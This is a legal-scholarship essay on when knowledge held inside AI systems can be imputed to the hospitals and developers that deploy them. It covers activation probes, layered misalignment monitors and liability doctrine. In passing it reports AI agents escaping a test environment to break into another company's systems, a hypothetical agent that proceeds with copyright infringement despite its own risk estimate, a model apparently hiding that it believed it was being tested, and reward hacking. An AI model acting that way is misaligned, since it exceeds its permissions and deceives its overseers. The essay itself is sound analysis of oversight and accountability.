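Hacker sees no difficulty in applying the German duty to organize information to knowledge that a machine produced. The duty concerns what the information is and whether the company passed it to the right people, so it matters little who first had it. An older German doctrine depends on a "knowledge representative", someone whose job includes receiving information and passing it on. Hacker would treat a sufficiently autonomous AI as the equivalent of such an employee. He also notes that imputation generally does not depend on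 whether the helper could be liable, so the AI would not have to be a legal person.

This reply works well when the legal question is how a company handles information. It is less useful for a crime that requires actual knowledge, because even if the court need not decide whether the holder of the information knew anything, it must still find someone who was aware of the danger. For the blood results, a German court could rely on the hospital's failure to pass them on, without deciding whether the agent that held them knew anything. Even if the pattern in the activations counts as implicit knowledge, it is harder to attribute to the hospital, which had no means of reading it.

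## Imputing the knowledge to the organization that deploys the system

If a nurse at the hospital had read the patient's blood results, a court would readily treat the hospital as knowing what she knew. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often follow, a principal has notice of a fact that its agent knows or has reason to know if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Blood results showing that a patient's kidneys are failing meet that condition because noticing kidney failure is part of a nurse's job.

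But perhaps only software read the results. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, a category that includes companies and governments but not computer programs, and its commentary treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under the Restatement, the assistant is therefore like a hospital's infusion pump, which the hospital has to maintain but which has no knowledge to pass on.

Several scholars have tried to close this gap without making software a legal person.

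### Servers as part of a company's mind

Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, worries that companies will escape liability as they shift work from employees to algorithms. He argues that courts should sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" the information on its servers and "intends" the decisions of its automated systems. He bases this argument on extended cognition, also called the extended mind, which is the theory behind Perrier's formula. A hospital, for example, relies on its patient records much as a forgetful man relies on his address book.

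Under the theory, a court would infer a company's state of mind from its pattern of harmful conduct, whether people or software produced the pattern. Suppose a lender's clerks reject qualified applicants from one ethnic group for years. A court might infer that the lender means to discriminate, even if no clerk admits it. If the lender then replaces the clerks with software that makes the same decisions, Diamantis would let the court draw the same inference.

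The hospital's case involves only one patient. A single missing warning looks like an accident whether a nurse or a program left it out, but twenty would be harder to explain that way.

Counting the information on the servers as the hospital's knowledge also leaves the problem of the three sums of money, because nobody at the hospital had put the prescription and the blood results together. Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness could supply that step, and the extended mind thesis would let the test cover blood results that only software had read.

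Perrier points out that the theory assumed reliable memory aids, such as a notebook that contains what its owner wrote, but a language model can generate a false answer. If the assistant had summarized the blood results as normal, the hospital's extended mind would have contained both the true figures and a false account of them. Perrier's formula therefore accounts for errors.

### Algorithms as employees

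Liability usually requires an act as well as a state of mind, and software makes both hard to attribute. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the death of Wanda Holbrook, a car plant worker killed in 2015 by an assembly robot that entered an area where it was not supposed to be. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Because he could not simply say that one of them had killed her, he had to find some earlier carelessness that had led to her death.

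Diamantis (2022) argues in *Employed Algorithms* that companies are responsible for what their employees do because they control and benefit from it, and that both reasons apply to algorithms. Under the paper's definition, a company employs an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. If the algorithm causes harm, the company is liable as if a human employee had caused it.

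The hospital would probably meet both conditions. It decides which documents the assistant reads and can switch the assistant off, and it saves the time its staff used to spend on discharge notes. The developer also has some control over the model and earns money from it, so the assistant might have two employers.

Treating the assistant as an employee raises the same disputes that arose over human employees. One of the assistant's agents had the prescription and another had the blood results, so under *respondeat superior* neither knew enough. A court following the First Circuit could add their knowledge together, but one following Judge Tatel would refuse, at least in a fraud case.

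It is also unclear how many employees the hospital has if its AI agents count as employees, because agents, unlike people, do not come in fixed units. Its engineers could give the whole job to one agent or divide it among ten, and they might choose based more on speed or cost than on patients. If a court required a single employee to have all the facts, that choice could determine whether the hospital knew of the danger.

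In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) has since listed criteria for any rule that holds a party liable for harm done by an algorithm. For example, the rule should produce good results and have a realistic chance of being adopted. He finds that most of the available rules fail these criteria.

### What a company's systems show about its intentions

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has a theory called systems intentionality that does not rely on the comparison to employees. It holds that a company reveals and carries out its intentions through the systems it adopts and operates. Suppose a gym's software keeps charging members after they cancel. A court could conclude that the gym intended the charges if the gym designed the system to work that way or kept it running after hundreds of complaints, even if nobody there decided to charge any particular member.

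This theory applies easily to an algorithm because the algorithm is one of the company's systems, and the court does not have to decide whether software can know anything. Justice Edelman made a similar suggestion about company procedures in the Kojics' case.

The theory works better for showing what a company knew in general than what it knew about one person. The hospital adopted the assistant to write discharge notes, not to send patients home with dangerous drugs. If earlier patients had come to harm in the same way and the hospital had changed nothing, a court could infer that it knew the assistant missed such dangers. That would not show that the hospital knew about this patient's kidneys. Whether general knowledge is enough depends on the offence. It might support a charge of knowingly running a dangerous system, but not one of knowingly giving this woman the wrong dose.

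### The German debate about machine knowledge

German law already requires organizations to get information to the right people, but courts developed that duty for human staff. Linke (2021), in *Digitale Wissensorganisation*, argues that the duty fails when no human ever takes note of the information. He would therefore treat the AI system as the starting point of attribution, where the knowledge is located before the law attributes it to the company. Biermann (2022), in *Wissenszurechnung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, agrees that AI systems can be starting points and finds that they fit existing German concepts.

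Some courts have partly adopted this kind of imputation. Linke cites rulings from Hamm, Saarbrücken and Frankfurt that attributed information to a business even though the business had obtained and processed the data entirely automatically.

Hacker's main argument for imputation is that a company that uses the system creates the risk that nobody will read the information. The company can reduce that risk through its choice of supplier and the way it organizes its work, while the people who deal with it have no control over either. Hacker adds the familiar worry that, without imputation, companies would keep incriminating facts away from senior staff.

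Linke does not treat everything within a system's reach as knowledge. He adapts a test by another legal scholar, Schrader, which has three steps:

1. The court defines exactly what the relevant law requires someone to know.
2. It lists the information that the system has actually processed. When Linke wrote, a system with internet access could consult more than 53 million Wikipedia articles, but on his account it knew nothing in them until it retrieved and processed them.
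3. It compares the two. If the system's information falls short, or the law requires an understanding of its legal significance, the court asks whether a human employee with the same information, thinking about the matter, would have reached the required conclusion.

Linke insists on "would" because asking whether the employee *could* have reached the conclusion would make the test one of carelessness. This partly answers Judge Tatel's objection to pooling. But the company may still count as knowing something that neither its staff nor its software had concluded.

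The result for the hospital depends on whether its two agents count as one system. Any doctor who read the prescription and the blood results together would see the danger. If the agents are separate systems, one has processed only the prescription and the other only the blood results, and the patient has to rely on the hospital's duty to combine them.

Software often reaches conclusions that are only probable. In one of Linke's examples, an insurer's system combines an application form with general medical information and infers an 80 percent probability that the applicant has asthma. He thinks this can be enough for knowledge, because the law does not require certainty from people either. How much confidence the law requires depends on the purpose of the rule.

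Attribution can also cause a company to lose its own claims. In another example, a man damages a company's scooter in September 2016 and fills in a form about the accident, which the company's software processes. No employee learns of it until 2020. Under German law the company has three years to claim, counted from the end of the year in which it learned what had happened and who was responsible. Linke treats the software's knowledge as the company's, so the deadline passed at the end of 2019.

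Linke's approach would make some facts easier to prove, because a log can record what a system processed, whereas a nurse's knowledge is in her head. The patient has no access to the hospital's log, but he expects German courts to make the deployer give a detailed account. If the deployer merely denied the allegation, the court would accept the patient's version. Linke would also consider making the deployer disprove the allegation, as the Federal Court of Justice did with manufacturers in a 1968 case about fowl pest.

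### Information that the system does not show

Hacker and Linke both impute a system's explicit knowledge, which staff can read, to the company. They disagree about implicit knowledge, such as the information about pollution encoded in the model of Hacker's hypothetical land company.

Hacker would attribute implicit knowledge to the company only if it had deliberately avoided finding out about the risk. A company might do this before anyone uses the model. For example, if a factory had handled toxic substances on a piece of land for years, the landowner might suspect pollution and choose an opaque model instead of investigating. The model's output might also be suspicious. If a bank's model keeps offering credit cards with complicated terms and hidden costs to people from poor neighbourhoods, the bank should suspect that the offers exploit customers who are likely to misunderstand the terms.

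He rejects a rule that attributes everything in the model to the company, because much of it has little effect on the output and no human employee could have discovered it. But a rule that attributed none of it would reward companies for replacing employees with opaque software. By choosing the right model, a company could do something like moving an awkward fact into its unconscious, which a person cannot choose to do.

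Linke would not attribute implicit knowledge when a human makes the final decision. He imagines a firm selling a company whose accounts include a €5 million debt owed to that company. The seller's AI system has worked out that the debt is worthless, but this information is spread across the middle layers of a neural network, and the seller's board never sees it. Linke concludes that the seller did not fraudulently conceal the problem. He reasons that a firm cannot control information it cannot retrieve, and that the cost of extracting it could keep small companies out of the market.

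In his view, Hacker's exceptions concern what human beings knew or suspected, so existing law already covers them. This is convincing for the polluted factory site but less so for the bank, where perhaps nobody suspected anything, though somebody should have.

Linke also doubts that companies would hide behind opaque models, because they want to learn what their systems have discovered. This is plausible for a firm considering buying a worthless debt, but a firm trying to sell polluted land has much less reason to find out.

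He makes a large exception for systems that act by themselves, and attributes their implicit knowledge too, because it influences what they do. In his example, a factory's software reorders parts from a supplier after the production line has reported that the last batch was defective. A buyer who knows of a defect can lose the right to complain about it, and no person was involved in this purchase.

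For the hospital, the two authors' rules would work out roughly as follows:

| How the hospital uses the assistant | Are the blood results the hospital's knowledge? | Is the pattern in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor checks and signs each note | Yes, for both authors | Linke: no. Hacker: only if the hospital closed its eyes to it |
| The assistant issues notes by itself | Yes, for both authors | Linke: yes. Hacker: only if the hospital closed its eyes to it |

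So under Linke's rule the hospital would know more if it removed the doctor. That may be a useful warning to hospitals, but his reason does not quite fit the story. The pattern had no visible influence on the note, which contained no warning. If the model never used the information, it is hard to say that the hospital acted on it.

Both authors wrote before developers began running probes in public products, and Linke expected the share of explicit knowledge to grow. A hospital that rents its model receives only the text the model produces. If a hospital hosted an open model and ran a probe on it, its staff could read the probe's score, which would make the reading explicit.

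Even Linke's approach does not apply to the most serious accusations. He accepts that it cannot be used under section 826 of the German Civil Code, which covers intentional and immoral harm.

### When an agent works against its principal

American law does not always impute an agent's knowledge to the principal. Under the adverse-interest exception in section 5.04 of the Restatement, a principal does not have notice of what its agent knows if the agent acts against it, intending to serve only the agent's own purposes or someone else's. If a bookkeeper steals from her employer, for example, it would be absurd to say that the employer knew about the theft all along because she did, and is therefore too late to claim on its insurance.

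A model that concealed a danger from the hospital might seem to be in the bookkeeper's position. Lawyers do not appear to have worked out how the exception would apply to such a model. Most of the debate concerns whether software can be a source of knowledge at all.

As worded, the exception would seldom help the hospital. It requires an intention to serve only someone other than the principal, and a missing warning is not evidence of that intention. The model may have failed to use the information, or it may have left out the warning to keep the note short, as the hospital had asked. The hospital would have a stronger case for the exception if the developer had taken money from a drug company and trained the model to leave out warnings about that company's products, because the model would then be serving someone else's purposes at the hospital's expense.

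Even then, the exception does not apply when a court needs to impute the knowledge to protect an outsider, such as the patient, who dealt with the principal in good faith. The principal also loses the exception if it knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did. The exception would therefore matter mostly in a dispute between the hospital and the developer over who should bear the loss.

The exception should be narrow because, if a hospital could rely on it whenever its model withheld something, hospitals with the least trustworthy models would have the strongest defence.

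### An insurer's computer and a trading program

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver who had let his car insurance lapse hit a pedestrian. He told his local State Farm agent about the accident and paid the premium, and the company's computer reinstated his policy with effect from before the accident. State Farm called this a mistake, but the Tenth Circuit held the company to the policy. The court blamed the error on the people who had programmed and supplied the computer, which it called an "unimaginative mechanical device".

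State Farm knew about the accident because a human agent knew, and the judges imputed his knowledge to the company in the ordinary way. The computer only acted inconsistently with that knowledge. People sometimes cite the case as an example of a company bound by its computer, but its treatment of knowledge is conventional. It would help the patient if a nurse had read the blood results and the assistant had then written a note that ignored them, but not if only the assistant had read them.

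In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades made without human involvement on either side. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault left its market with almost no offers, and a B2C2 trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual price. Maxime Boonen, who wrote the program, had set that price in advance for when market data ran short. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

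Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known it, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs made a contract. The majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, so Quoine lost.

This works for a program like Boonen's, which always gives the same response to the same input. He chose the price and could explain why. No one at the developer wrote a comparable rule about kidney patients. The model's behaviour came from training on an enormous amount of text, and the engineers who ran the training may never have thought about the drug. They could not have known about the patient's blood results, which did not exist yet.

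The programmer is also the wrong person to examine when deciding what the hospital knew. Boonen worked for B2C2, so his knowledge could count as B2C2's. The people who trained the hospital's model work for the developer, so their knowledge might show what the developer knew, but not what the hospital knew.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning what had happened. That question suits a trained model better because it does not require a programmer who foresaw the situation. It also resembles the third step of Linke's test, in which a court imagines a human employee with the system's information. The drawback is again that the court would be deciding what someone ought to have realized.

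### The conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged

Several lawsuits against OpenAI raise the question of what a company knows when its software has marked a conversation as dangerous. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so these cases do not have to separate the deployer's knowledge from the developer's. The plaintiffs' allegations and OpenAI's answers are not court findings.

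Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the company never stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

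The flags described in the complaint are automated scores, and the Raines' case does not depend on an employee having read them. Such scores are not an agent's knowledge under the Restatement, but they would be explicit knowledge under Linke's approach, because the software produced a readable result and OpenAI could have arranged for someone to see it. Diamantis's extended mind theory would probably lead to the same answer as Linke's. A court could also avoid deciding what OpenAI knew by asking whether it was negligent in designing a system that flagged messages and did so little about them.

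The cases that followed the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are different because people had looked at the shooter's account. OpenAI said that automated tools and human investigators had identified the account in June 2025 and that the company had banned it. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Victims' families allege that OpenAI knew enough to warn someone.

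Section 5.03 imputes the investigators' knowledge to OpenAI without any theory of machine knowledge, because they were OpenAI's own people and what they learned was material to their job. The dispute is about what the investigators knew. A person can read violent messages without knowing that an attack will happen, though awareness of a high probability can be enough in criminal law. The families must also show that OpenAI had a duty to act on what its staff had read.

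State governments have brought broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

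A claim that a company misdescribed its product depends mainly on what its staff knew about the product as a whole, not on whether anyone read the flag on a particular conversation. A weekly report showing how many conversations the software had flagged, and how few anyone had followed up, could be better evidence of that knowledge than any single flag, if somebody at the company had read the report.

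## Imputing the knowledge to developers who can inspect the model

Unlike the hospital, the developer could have read the model's activations, and it already had a probe for dangerous doses. But none of its employees had heard of the patient or read her records, so they had no knowledge of the risk to her that ordinary imputation could attribute to the developer. The case against the developer therefore depends on what it could have found out.

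### When a system predicts the harm it causes

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, make this case most forcefully. They want courts to use the way an AI system works as evidence about the people who built and used it, without treating the system as a person. They treat the goals built into the system as evidence of the developer's intent, its safeguards as evidence of how careful the developer was, and its predictions as evidence of what the developer could have foreseen. A developer, they argue, can't credibly call an outcome unforeseeable if the system it built and profited from could predict it. They compare such a developer to a drug company that denies foreseeing a side effect its own clinical data had predicted.

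In the paper's hypothetical, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Its log records a high probability of infringement, then a decision to proceed because of its objective. The developer's own testers had also reported that the system repeatedly used infringement as the quickest way to do its job, so the developer could hardly claim that the copying was unexpected.

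The argument is attractive because it doesn't require a court to decide whether the software knew anything, and it relies on a familiar kind of evidence. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California court treated Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew of the risks in the Pinto's fuel system. But Ford's employees had written those analyses, whereas perhaps nobody ever opened CreatorBot's log. Mukherjee and Chang address this difference by attributing only constructive knowledge to the developer. An unread log can show that the developer was careless but not, by itself, that anyone there was aware of the danger and went ahead.

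The argument is also of little use when the system's prediction is wrong. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it after a collision. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and ordered the car to pull over. The system had the relevant data but never predicted the harm. A court would have to find fault with the car's design to hold Cruise responsible.

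### Everything in the training data

Mukherjee and Chang find machine foresight in both the "embedded knowledge" that a model absorbs from its training data and the risk assessments that the system produces as it runs. The argument from training data would attribute foresight far too broadly.

They write that if the training data describe a known risk, the developer can't later claim ignorance of it, because training is "functionally a form of research". They leave courts to settle the limits. But they also say that training data often include a significant part of the public internet. Suppose someone complained on a gardening forum that a certain brand of ladder has a loose third rung. Under their rule, every developer whose data included the forum would know about the rung, along with every drug side effect and car fault discussed in the data. The web also contains many false and contradictory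 claims, so if another gardener had called the same ladder safe, the developer would apparently know that it was both faulty and safe.

Training differs from research because nobody has to read the results. Engineers can train a model on ten thousand case reports without reading any of them, whereas a doctor who studied the same reports would come away with findings. Linke's treatment of Wikipedia is more sensible, since he would count an article as known only once the system had retrieved and processed it.

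Even if a court accepted the argument, most of this information would not be about the model. Medical textbooks in the training data explain that some drugs build up when the kidneys fail, which any pharmacist knows, but the patient's lawyer needs to show that the developer should have known its model leaves out such warnings. A drug company's clinical data are about the drug it sells, whereas the textbooks were written before this model existed and contain nothing about it.

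A narrower version of the argument still holds. Suppose the developer's staff chose 5,000 discharge notes to train the model further for hospital work, and many of the notes were about patients who had suffered because someone missed a kidney problem. It would be fair to expect the staff to know roughly what was in a collection they had assembled.

### Warnings from the system itself

Risk assessments are a much better basis for imputing knowledge than training data, because a confidence score or a logged warning concerns the case at hand, and staff can find it without working out what billions of web pages imply. Mukherjee and Chang treat these records as evidence of what a reasonable person with the same tool would have foreseen.

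Mukherjee and Chang compare the developer with the tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). The federal appeals court in New York held the owner of two tugs liable for barges that sank in a gale, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Mukherjee and Chang write that the tugboat owner had failed to acquire the means of knowing, while the developer already has the warnings and ignores them. That is fair if someone saw the warnings, but a developer whose software logs three million of them a day, most of them false alarms, would struggle to pick out the real ones.

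The hospital's case is harder still, because the model produced no warning. The pattern in its activations carried information about the dose, but someone would have had to apply a probe to turn it into a score or a log entry. The patient's lawyers would not find the pattern in the developer's files unless someone had saved the activations. If the developer kept the note and the same version of the model, it could run the note again and apply the probe to show what the probe could have detected at the time, but nobody would have had that result until after the harm. The developer's responsibility therefore depends on which tools it should have been using beforehand.

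### What a manufacturer has to find out

Product liability law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Those can include risks that the manufacturer didn't notice. The Restatement's commentary combines constructive knowledge with a duty to test by charging a seller "with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal".

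A manufacturer also has a legal duty to know its field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), an insulation worker's asbestos suit, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". An expert keeps up with published research, so a manufacturer can't excuse itself by saying its staff hadn't read the studies. Basu and colleagues have published evidence that a probe can detect clinical hazards in a model that often leaves them out of its answers. They tested a small, old model, but a developer that sells an assistant to hospitals should know of such results and check whether its own model does the same.

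A manufacturer often has a defence if nobody could have discovered the risk with the scientific knowledge of the time. American lawyers usually call this the state-of-the-art defence. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, contains a version of it. The Directive's standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company itself knew, and it can include knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer keeps control of a model it hosts on its own servers, so it may have to follow new research for as long as hospitals use the model.

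Developers have a reasonable argument for some such defence. Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, says that a company can learn only so much in a lab before it releases a model, and that some failures appear only in real use. She proposes looking for them in users' responses to the model. OpenAI has also made monitoring during deployment part of how it tests models, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). The limits of laboratory testing are therefore a good excuse for missing a strange new failure on the first day, but a poor one after a year of complaints. They do not excuse failing to test whether a hospital assistant warns about risks to kidney patients, because any pharmacist could have suggested that test before release.

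It's less certain that American product liability law applies to AI models. Mukherjee and Chang report that courts have often refused to treat software as a product, which leaves injured people to sue for negligence. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, by distinguishing the chatbot's design from what it wrote. The hospital patient might not need a product liability claim, because a negligence case would also depend on what a careful developer would have done.

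Either claim concerns a general risk, so the patient could win damages by showing that the developer should have known its model omits warnings, even if nobody there had heard of her. Showing this would not prove that the developer knowingly endangered her.

### When a careful developer has to run a probe

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, later reduced negligence to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Someone is careless if

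B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Mukherjee and Chang would use the AI system's own risk estimates for P and L. Since a probe prevents only some of the harm, its cost should be compared with the losses it would actually avoid.

Suppose the developer's model writes a million discharge notes a year, and 100 of them omit a warning that the patient needs to avoid serious harm. Each omission causes an average loss of $500,000. A probe catches 80 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on about 20,000 other notes. Each false alarm costs $20 in pharmacist time, and the probe costs $1 million a year to build and maintain.

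Loss avoided = 80 × $500,000 = $40 million

Burden = $1 million + (20,000 × $20) = $1.4 million

On these figures the developer would be careless not to run the probe. But suppose the hospitals' pharmacy software already catches 97 of the 100 omissions. If the probe caught 80 percent of the remaining three, it would prevent losses of about $1.2 million a year, which is less than the probe costs.

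A probe is seldom the only possible safeguard, so the comparison with others matters. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which instructions and further training often steered a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. The developer might restore the missing warnings by instructing the model to check every drug against the patient's kidney function, or by having another program review the note. If either worked as well as a probe, a court would have no reason to insist on one.

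The calculation also assumes that someone had thought of this danger. The same model may help lawyers, pilots and gardeners, and the developer can't train a probe for everything that might go wrong in their work. The developer's duty should depend on how it sells the model. A company that markets a discharge assistant to hospitals can expect patients with failing kidneys, so it has more reason to build a probe for them than a company that offers a general chatbot.

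Lawyers would also compare the developer with its competitors. Google already runs probes in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are, in order, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company monitors outside customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, such as a search program.

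Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey warns that text-only monitors may catch less in future because more of a model's reasoning happens without appearing in words. A developer that has reached this conclusion would find it hard to argue later that reading the text was obviously enough.

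Google's probes detect misuse and OpenAI's monitors detect misbehaving models, rather than unintentional medical mistakes. These systems show that a developer can afford to run probes on a great deal of traffic, but not that careful developers use probes to detect dangerous doses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can efficiently detect models cheating on their tasks in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in reporting this, but a plaintiff could cite the result as evidence that such monitoring is practical.

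The developer could still be negligent even if no competitor had a probe for dangerous doses. Hand warned in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". In this respect, negligence law can be more demanding than Diamantis's test, under which a conclusion isn't obvious if no comparable company's systems would reach it.

A company's own published standards could also count against it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). If OpenAI had continued such a run without that documentation, a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the paper to a jury. But the company describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as something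 it is still working towards. Courts need not turn every such goal into a legal minimum, and doing so would give companies a reason to set fewer goals.

### Five degrees of access

A developer that "can inspect" its model may have engineers who could build a suitable tool, or it may already have a report about the danger on its chief executive's desk. The table applies the main views to five such situations. The first four columns of answers are about whether the developer knew of the danger to this patient, and the last is about whether it should have discovered the risk.

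| What the developer has | One informed employee | Adding up what employees know | Duty to bring information together | Software as a source of knowledge | Product liability and Operational Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could build a probe | No | No | No, unless nearly all comparable developers have one | No | Only if a careful expert would have built one |
| It has a probe but does not run it | No | No | Only if nearly all comparable developers run one | No | Only if a careful developer would have run it |
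| The probe runs, but nobody reads the result | No | No | Probably, if it could easily send the result to someone | Yes | Very likely |
| A researcher reads the result | Yes, if it matters to the researcher's job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone with authority receives a report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The column on bringing information together also counts information on the company's servers.)

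It can be hard to tell whether a developer left a tool unused or had not yet built it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which said that the company's "currently deployed" monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

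"Currently deployed" refers to the time of the report, so the sentence doesn't establish whether the monitor was ready in July. If it was, a court would want to know why nobody had switched it on. If engineers built it afterwards, a plaintiff would have to show that they should have built it sooner. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to safety measures that a company took after an accident, though they may admit such evidence if the company denies that the measure was feasible.

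The same incident shows that a developer may lose access to a model. Henry reports that outside investigators from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A developer that can't run a model can't read its activations unless it saved them.

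The views differ most when the probe runs and nobody reads the result. This can happen with OpenAI's layers even when they work as intended, because software handles a signal several times before a person becomes involved. If an AI reviewer wrongly dismisses a probe's reading, employees may never hear of it. Linke would say that the developer knew, because its software had produced a readable result. American courts that require an informed employee would say it didn't, and the ruling in Sulyma's case supports them, since having access to information doesn't amount to actual knowledge.

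Constructive knowledge fits this situation better. The developer had paid for the probe, run it and got the result, so one more step would have brought the danger to someone's attention. How careless the developer was to skip that step depends on how often the probe raises false alarms and what the developer did to sort them from real ones.

Once a researcher reads a result, ordinary imputation may be enough, but the researcher may have learned only something general. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One language model translates an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions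 tend to become more informative. The researchers found cases in which Claude appeared to believe that it was being tested but didn't say so.

Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement of Agency*, what Anthropic's researchers learned counted as the company's knowledge because it was material to their work, whether or not the board discussed it. If a researcher at the hospital's supplier had found that the model registers dangerous doses but often omits the warning, the supplier would have known about the flaw in its product but not about the patient.

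Under most American rules, a junior employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a report to someone with authority adds little to what the company knows. It adds more where the law requires a senior person's involvement, as section 826 of the German Civil Code does. It also lets a court judge how the company responded. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that one internal email about a risk might be moderately strong evidence against a developer, while a series of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would be much stronger.

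Some developers have set up channels for such reports. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra's internal use alerts people who can stop the work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports on problems from the previous six months. A developer that has published a report on a problem can no longer dispute that it knew about the problem, and has to defend what it did next.

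Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. One of them might read a worrying result before any employee did. Under the law of agency, the evaluator's knowledge would not automatically be imputed to Anthropic, because imputation normally requires someone who acts for the company and under its control, and an evaluator under Anthropic's control would not be independent. The company would learn of the problem when the evaluator reported it.

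### Open models, and deployers who cannot look

The positions reverse if the hospital runs an open model on its own machines. The hospital can then inspect the activations, while the developer never sees the patient's records.

Outsiders already have some of the tools they would need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their translator for popular open models, and the code for making more. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, with an online demonstration on an open Qwen model.

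Not everyone who downloads an open model should be treated as knowing whatever these tools could reveal. Treating them all this way would repeat the error about training data. The expert standard applies to the manufacturer, while a hospital need only take the care that a competent hospital would. Orgad and colleagues explain that users of interpretability methods must understand a model's internals deeply and learn specialized software. Few hospitals employ anyone who could do this. The position would change if a supplier sold the assistant with a ready-made probe that put a warning on the pharmacist's screen, because the hospital would then need almost no expertise to use it.

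The developer of an open model still has to test it before release. Testing can reveal that the model omits warnings about dangerous doses, and the developer can publish that finding for anyone who downloads the weights. The developer can't be expected to discover what the model represented about one patient on a hospital's private server. An outside researcher who finds the flaw first and publishes it is not the developer's agent, but an expert developer ought to read the paper.

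A hospital that rents its model has a good excuse for not reading the activations, because it cannot inspect them. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if a developer designs a system so that users can't see what its sub-agents are doing, the design causes the users' ignorance, and more of the blame belongs to the developer. The same applies to hidden activations. This reasoning does not excuse the hospital for overlooking the prescription and the blood results in its own logs. The hospital could also have asked, before signing the contract, what the developer monitored, and it could have paid for alerts about dangerous doses.

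The hospital might instead have forbidden the developer's staff to read patients' records. The developer could then fairly say, like the Kojics' bank, that confidentiality limited what it could be expected to know. But a probe can run without anyone reading the note and send only a warning back to the hospital. Confidentiality would therefore explain why no engineer had read about the patient's kidneys, but not why the developer had left the probe switched off.

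## Whether information that no part has put together counts as knowledge

A court that adds up what employees know can find that a company knew something no employee had worked out, and Linke's approach can have the same result for an AI system. Neither of the hospital's two agents had concluded that the dose was dangerous. Whether they knew it together depends partly on what knowledge means for a group and partly on how well AI systems combine the information their parts hold.

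### What a group knows, according to logicians

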